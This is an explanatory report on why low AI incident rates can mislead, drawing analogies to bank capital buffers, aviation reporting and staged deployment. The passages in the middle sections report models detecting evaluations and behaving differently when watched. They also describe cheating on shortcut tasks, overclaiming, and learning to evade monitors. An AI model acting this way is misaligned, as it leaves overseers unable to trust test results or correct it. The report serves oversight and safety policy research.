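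Programmers could test many individual systems directly by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy. Such a test could show whether a payroll program would have failed, but not whether simultaneous failures would have spread from one company to another. Repairing important systems that failed the test was probably worthwhile. Some of the remaining money may well have gone to systems that would have worked without repairs.

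AI safeguards need the same comparison. Suppose a filter blocks 40 commands in a quarter and the company still has 2 incidents. If half of the blocked commands would have done harm, there would have been 22 incidents without the filter, so it prevented 20. If none would have done harm, it prevented nothing. A manager who looks only at the 2 incidents can't tell these cases apart and might drop a valuable filter or keep a useless one. Re-running a sample of the blocked commands on a copy of the system would help, although people might also be more careful if they knew there was no filter.

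Hardt proves that if the feedback and the underlying danger stay constant, a company can estimate from its record alone how many incidents would have occurred had it forecast none. Suppose it forecasts 10 incidents and sees 6, then forecasts 6 and sees 8. Lowering the forecast by 4 raised the count by 2, so each predicted incident prevents half an incident, and a forecast of zero would have led to 11. The calculation fails if the feedback or the danger changes between rounds. Chance alone also typically moves a count of 8 by about 3, so the estimate would be far more reliable with thousands of incidents than with a handful.

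### Better scores without better behavior

Kehrenberg and colleagues state Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In their example, a family learns that a school's model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success, and buys books to raise the prediction. Incident rates can be gamed in a similar way. An employee whose bonus depends on a low rate can record a failure as the user's mistake, or split each session into two, which halves the rate per session.

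The law covers only part of the problem, because a response can make a forecast wrong even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. For example, drivers who want to get home can crowd onto the route a navigation system recommends and make it slower than predicted.

Developers test language models to estimate how often they will misbehave after release, but many models can recognize a test and may act differently in one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures this ability, points out that the resulting estimate can be too low or too high. A model may behave well because testers are watching, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

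A study from November 2026 found that a test made models look worse than they were in use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test called "Respect warnings" with how they behaved in similar cases in anonymized records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned an evaluation in their written reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of cases in real use.

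The models' inferences about the test's purpose mattered more than whether they recognized the test. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, perhaps because it treated a genuine warning as an attack. The test therefore partly measured how well the models inferred its purpose. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

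An informal experiment from the same month found the opposite error. peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, and described the results in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task, and it seemed to peralice to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

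If the gap between 34 and 7 percent carried over to real use, the test would understate the incident rate almost fivefold. In the target-rate model, managers who relied on the test would settle on a margin about 1.6 units too small, and the true incident rate would be almost five times their target.

### How to tell whether a model has recognized a test

Developers most often look for statements in a model's reasoning that it is being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic found such statements in about 9 percent of transcripts from one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam makes such statements in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar for most of the tests, which is somewhat reassuring, but the report acknowledges that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

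Evidence from inside models supports that caution. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that all of them represent tests and real use differently in at least some layers. This doesn't show that the difference affects their behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites another in which removing reasoning about being tested increased covert actions. The effect probably depends on the model and the test, so a developer can't correct every score by the same amount.

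Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, considers it possible that its models recognize tests more consistently, and understand human monitoring better, than researchers believe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

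Efforts to improve scores may make them less informative. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* argues that developers who train models on evaluations teach them what evaluations look like. Training a model against a monitor carries a similar risk, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of stopping the behavior the monitor was meant to catch.

A falling rate of misbehavior in tests may only mean that auditors are detecting a smaller share of it. EleutherAI suggests keeping old models and audits so that researchers can compare them with newer ones. Running new audits on an old model can reveal what earlier auditors missed. Running old audits on a new model gives results that are harder to interpret because, as OpenAI has warned, a newer model may recognize a test as artificial when its predecessor did not.

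## Ways to keep safety margins from shrinking in quiet periods

By the time an audit shows that a low incident rate was misleading, a company may have dismissed the people who checked its agent's work. After the 2008 crisis, bank regulators tried to prevent a similar problem by making banks add to their safety margins while conditions were still good.

### A reserve built in good times

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra equity that regulators require from banks when lending across the economy grows too fast, and stop requiring when a crisis arrives. A bank that considers its loans safe still needs more equity before it can expand, so the buffer acts on the step from risk estimate to decision. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, says in its current guidance, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), that the main aim is to keep banks lending through a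 crisis and that slowing the boom beforehand is a side benefit.

Regulators start with the ratio of private debt to GDP and measure how far it has risen above its long-run trend. If this gap is 2 percentage points or less, the standard guide suggests no buffer. At 10 points it suggests 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Between those limits, the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* uses the formula

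buffer = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

A gap of 6 points gives 1.25 percent, so a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of equity. Regulators can depart from the guide. They announce increases up to 12 months ahead, but cuts take effect at once.

The analysis behind the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) also found that bank losses performed badly as a trigger for raising the buffer. Losses are low in both mild and extreme booms, so low losses don't show how much risk is building up. An AI company that wanted a similar rule should therefore watch how fast use and permissions are growing rather than how long it has gone without an incident.

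Regulators first used the buffer on a large scale in 2020. That March, the Bank of England (2020) cut the UK buffer from 1 percent to zero instead of letting it rise to 2 percent by December as planned. It estimated that the cut freed £23 billion of capital, enough to support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. In *With a little help from my friends*, Reinhardt and van Hombeeck (2020) estimated that banks worldwide held about $73 billion of capital because of these buffers at the end of 2019, and that regulators had released $64 billion of it by mid-2020.

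The release seems to have helped, though estimates of its effect vary widely. *The Impact of the Countercyclical Capital Buffer on Credit* (Bedayo and Galán, 2024) examined 170 banks in 25 EU countries and found that the release raised lending growth by up to 0.65 percentage points for about nine months among banks with the least spare capital. It also summarizes a study that found 5.6 points more lending by banks in countries that released the buffer. *Doubling Down* (Jude and Levieuge, 2024) found that a one-point release lowered interest rates on corporate loans by about 0.11 percentage points relative to comparison countries. Governments and central banks were also supporting lending in other ways, so the buffer's contribution is hard to isolate.

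There is less evidence that building up a buffer restrains a boom. Bedayo and Galán found that raising the buffer reduced lending only briefly, and only at the banks with the least spare capital. The buffer therefore does little to slow a boom, but banks can also build up this reserve without cutting lending much.

The larger problem in 2020 was that many regulators had built up very little buffer to release. Authorities in the EU's banking union released more than €140 billion of capital, but only €6 billion came from domestic countercyclical buffers (ECB, 2023). In *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, Döme and Sigmund (2025) found that European authorities don't follow the standard guide when they set this buffer. Döme and Sigmund calculate that if authorities had applied the guide before the 2008 crisis, European banks would have had enough capital to cover the €240 billion that governments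 spent on stabilizing them.

For a company that uses AI agents, the reserve would be what it needs when an agent suddenly becomes unreliable, such as backups, money to compensate customers, and people who can approve commands or do the work themselves. Suppose manual approval takes a reviewer six minutes per session. Restoring it for 100,000 sessions a quarter would take 10,000 hours, or about 20 people working 500 hours each. A million sessions would take 200 people. The company could instead keep 20 reviewers for the most dangerous tenth of those million sessions and plan to switch the agent off for the rest. It would have to train those reviewers before expanding its use of the agent, however few incidents it had seen.

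Keeping reviewers in reserve costs wages, although they can do other work between emergencies. Bank regulators release a buffer in a crisis by relaxing a requirement, while a company hit by a wave of incidents should call on its reserve reviewers so that it can make its rules stricter. The company also has good reason to tighten its rules at once and loosen them slowly, whereas bank regulators raise the buffer slowly and cut it at once.

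### Floors that ignore the recent record

Many bank regulators now require banks to hold a capital buffer even when risks look normal. By November 2024, at least 17 jurisdictions had adopted or were adopting such a buffer, set at 0.5 to 2 percent, according to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024). They do this because regulators can miss a dangerous boom and because some shocks have nothing to do with lending. The Bank of England, for example, released its buffer after the Brexit referendum and again in the pandemic, and it could not have built one up in anticipation of either.

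A minimum safety margin at an AI company would likewise apply regardless of the latest incident count. In the earlier target-rate model, managers let the margin shrink to 1.6 while the hazard was 0.5 percent, so the incident rate rose to four times the target when the hazard returned to 2 percent.

If the managers may never go below a margin of 2.5, the rate is 0.04 percent during the quiet period and rises to only 0.16 percent, or 1.6 times the target, when the hazard returns to 2 percent. That is the same rate the safest agent in that model reaches. But the company pays for more supervision during the quiet period than its own risk tolerance requires.

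The floor has to be based on something other than recent experience. The Dutch central bank based its 2 percent buffer mainly on past crises, including €12 billion of accumulated losses at Dutch banks between 2007 and 2016. British regulators also use stress tests, which estimate what banks would lose in a severe recession. An AI company could base its floor on its worst quarter, or on tests in which experts attack its agent. It should lower the floor only if the agent does better in such tests, because otherwise a few quiet years could lead it to lower the floor too.

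Financial models give some support for keeping a limit fixed rather than moving it strongly against the cycle. In a model by Aymanns and colleagues, a rule that let a bank borrow more when prices were volatile could cause swings, because the bank's extra buying made prices even more volatile. When the bank was large or heavily indebted, the best rule was close to constant leverage.

### Evidence stated before each expansion

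Besides setting a minimum level of supervision, a company can expand deployment in stages to limit how fast exposure grows. The default matters a great deal, because if a company expands unless somebody proves that expanding is dangerous, those who urge caution carry the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did before *Challenger*'s last launch. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* proposes that a company should stay at its current stage until it has positive evidence of safety, and should set criteria for going back a stage.

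Suppose the software company runs 10,000 sessions a quarter and wants to run 100,000. It will accept an average of at most 5 serious incidents in the larger quarter, or 1 in 20,000 sessions. By the rule of three, it needs 60,000 clean sessions for 95 percent confidence, which would take six quarters at its current pace. It could also allow for an incident or two if it runs a longer trial:

| Serious incidents allowed | Sessions needed | Chance that a good agent passes |
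|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 75% |
| 2 | 126,000 | 87% |

The good agent in the table causes one serious incident in 100,000 sessions, one-fifth of the rate the company will accept. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing in every row. Nearly half of good agents fail the strictest-looking trial, but fewer fail a longer one.

The company has to choose its row in advance, because if it starts with the first row and moves down one after each incident, an agent at the limit passes about 9 percent of the time.

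Tenfold steps are very large for this kind of evidence. After any number of sessions without a serious incident, the upper bound is 3 expected incidents over the same number of further sessions, and 30 over ten times as many. A company that expands tenfold after each clean stage can therefore never rule out 30 serious incidents in the next. To lower that bound to 3, it would first have to complete as many clean sessions as the next stage contains.

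Six quarters is also longer than many models stay in use. Barkett and his co-authors want each new generation of more capable systems to have its own evidence of safety, with earlier deployments serving as "precedent rather than proof". If the company restarted its count with every new version, it might never finish. It could run 60,000 simulated sessions much faster, but the model might recognize the simulation. A company would have to combine a shorter trial with attack tests, replays of earlier failures and safeguards that limit the damage, and state beforehand how much evidence each must provide.

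### Learning when little goes wrong

Near-miss reports act on the second step of the loop, in which somebody notices an event and writes it down. Suppose an agent attempts 10 destructive commands a quarter and one in 50 does harm. If the attempts double to 20, the company will probably notice. But the expected number of harmful incidents rises only from 0.2 to 0.4, and a quarter will probably have none at either rate.

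Aviation's best-known system for such reports is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. The FAA generally doesn't punish accidental violations that people report within ten days. Barkett and his co-authors recommend a similar no-fault system for AI.

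American pilots reported more near-collisions when they had immunity and fewer when they didn't, which shows that protection affects how much people report, but not that it made flying safer. Voluntary reports also can't provide an incident rate, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. Experts have to read the reports, and immunity may occasionally protect someone careless. But a report can describe how a failure happened, which is often more useful to other companies than a count.

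Planted tests can measure how much supervisors miss. Airport scanners already insert fake images of weapons into pictures of real luggage. A company could show its programmers a fake dangerous command that never runs, even if they approve it. The tests may also improve attention, since planted targets have made people somewhat less likely to miss rare objects in visual searches.

Suppose programmers catch 40 of 100 planted commands. If they notice real incidents about as often, 20 logged incidents would mean about 50 occurred, or between about 40 and 67 allowing for chance. Managers who dropped an approval step could then tell whether the incident rate had fallen or people were just noticing less. The estimate is too low if planted commands are easier to spot than real ones.

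If programmers see 50 planted test commands for every real threat, they may assume that anything alarming is another test. They should therefore learn which commands were planted only after deciding what to do.

Google has used planned outages to stop people from relying too much on Chubby, an internal service that helps other programs coordinate their work. Google's *Service Level Objectives* recounts that users overestimated Chubby's availability. Some teams built programs that couldn't work without it, so its rare failures caused failures elsewhere. Now, if Chubby has been more reliable than its target during a quarter, Google's engineers switch it off for a while, which exposes programs that depend on it too heavily.

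Planned outages act on the last step of the loop, in which a good record changes how people use a system. The software company could switch off its agent for one working day a quarter and see which jobs nobody can do by hand anymore. It would lose about 1.6 percent of the agent's work. A hospital would need more care, perhaps trying one ward at a time with extra staff. Google's account is good evidence that the method reveals hidden dependence, but an outage can't show how often an agent causes harm while it is running.

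### Staff and auditors who can stop a release

Each of these measures can fail if the people responsible for a launch can also waive it. Barkett and his co-authors propose that safety staff should report to managers who aren't responsible for release dates, and should be able to stop a release without the managers responsible for the date overruling them. If an employee objects on safety grounds, the company would have to answer in writing and send the objection to someone outside the launch team. Before each release, staff would imagine that it had ended in disaster and work out which decisions could have led to that.

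The evidence for these proposals comes from disasters, not from comparisons of companies that did and didn't adopt them. It also shows how safety staff can lose their independence or their resources. A congressional investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX found that managers at the Federal Aviation Administration had overruled their own engineers' concerns about certification. NASA reformed its safety organization after *Challenger*, then cut the organization's staff when budgets tightened. Safety staff therefore need a protected budget as well as a separate line of command.

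Outside audits can change the estimate of risk, because auditors may interpret a record with few incidents more skeptically than the company does. Barkett and his co-authors want evaluators to have access and funding that don't depend on the developer, and the right to publish. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the aviation regulator and publishes its findings. Döme and Sigmund's study of bank buffers suggests that funding matters, since how countries pay for bank supervision was one of the main influences on the buffers they set. However, audits take time and give more people access to sensitive models and trade secrets.

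### What developers and lawmakers have adopted

By early December 2026, frontier developers had adopted parts of several of these measures. OpenAI's monitoring of reinforcement learning works like a floor because it applies to every run above a certain capability, even when nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on later ones works the same way. Both are voluntary policies that the companies can change.

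OpenAI also expands access in stages, but it has not published a minimum number of incident-free sessions or a maximum incident rate for moving a model to the next stage. Its proposal for structured safety documentation before each frontier training run comes closest to requiring positive evidence.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before they release a new frontier model, which gives the demand for fresh evidence some legal force. The law's reporting rule on deception by models also covers events that hurt nobody. Large developers must give employees a way to report serious dangers anonymously within the company. But SB 53 doesn't create a system for companies to learn from one another's near misses. It also doesn't require an independent audit, only that developers describe how they use outside evaluators.

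Outside review has therefore depended on developers' consent, as METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI did.

A developer that adopts costly safeguards alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Bank regulators reduce this problem by applying a country's buffer to foreign banks' lending there as well as to domestic banks. Almost half of the $73 billion that banks held in these buffers at the end of 2019 was for loans abroad. An AI law could similarly base requirements on where people use a model rather than where its developer is based.

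### The cost of too much caution

Wide safety margins can lead to more deaths when they delay a system that is safer than what it replaces. Waymo's figures imply about 0.2 fewer crashes with serious injury or death per million miles than the human benchmark. At that rate, if a rule delayed 100 million robotaxi miles and people drove them instead, about 20 more such crashes would occur. Regulators who count only robotaxi crashes would miss these additional crashes.

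That argument is strongest for roads and conditions like those in the record. Applying a floor only to the use in doubt can preserve most of the benefit elsewhere. California's ban on freeway driving, for example, left Waymo's city service running.

Safeguards can also fail if they interrupt people so often that users switch them off, as many did with Claude Code's permission prompts. The stricter version of the automated check described earlier caught 93.4 percent of dangerous actions, compared with 83 percent for the milder version, but it also blocked far more ordinary actions.

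The stricter version of the check would prevent more harm than the milder one if every user kept it on. If all users face the same danger and only the stricter version gets switched off, it stops fewer dangerous actions in total than the milder one once more than about 11 percent of users have switched it off. The threshold is lower if those users do the most dangerous work. A developer that makes a check stricter should therefore record how many people turn it off and for what kind of work.
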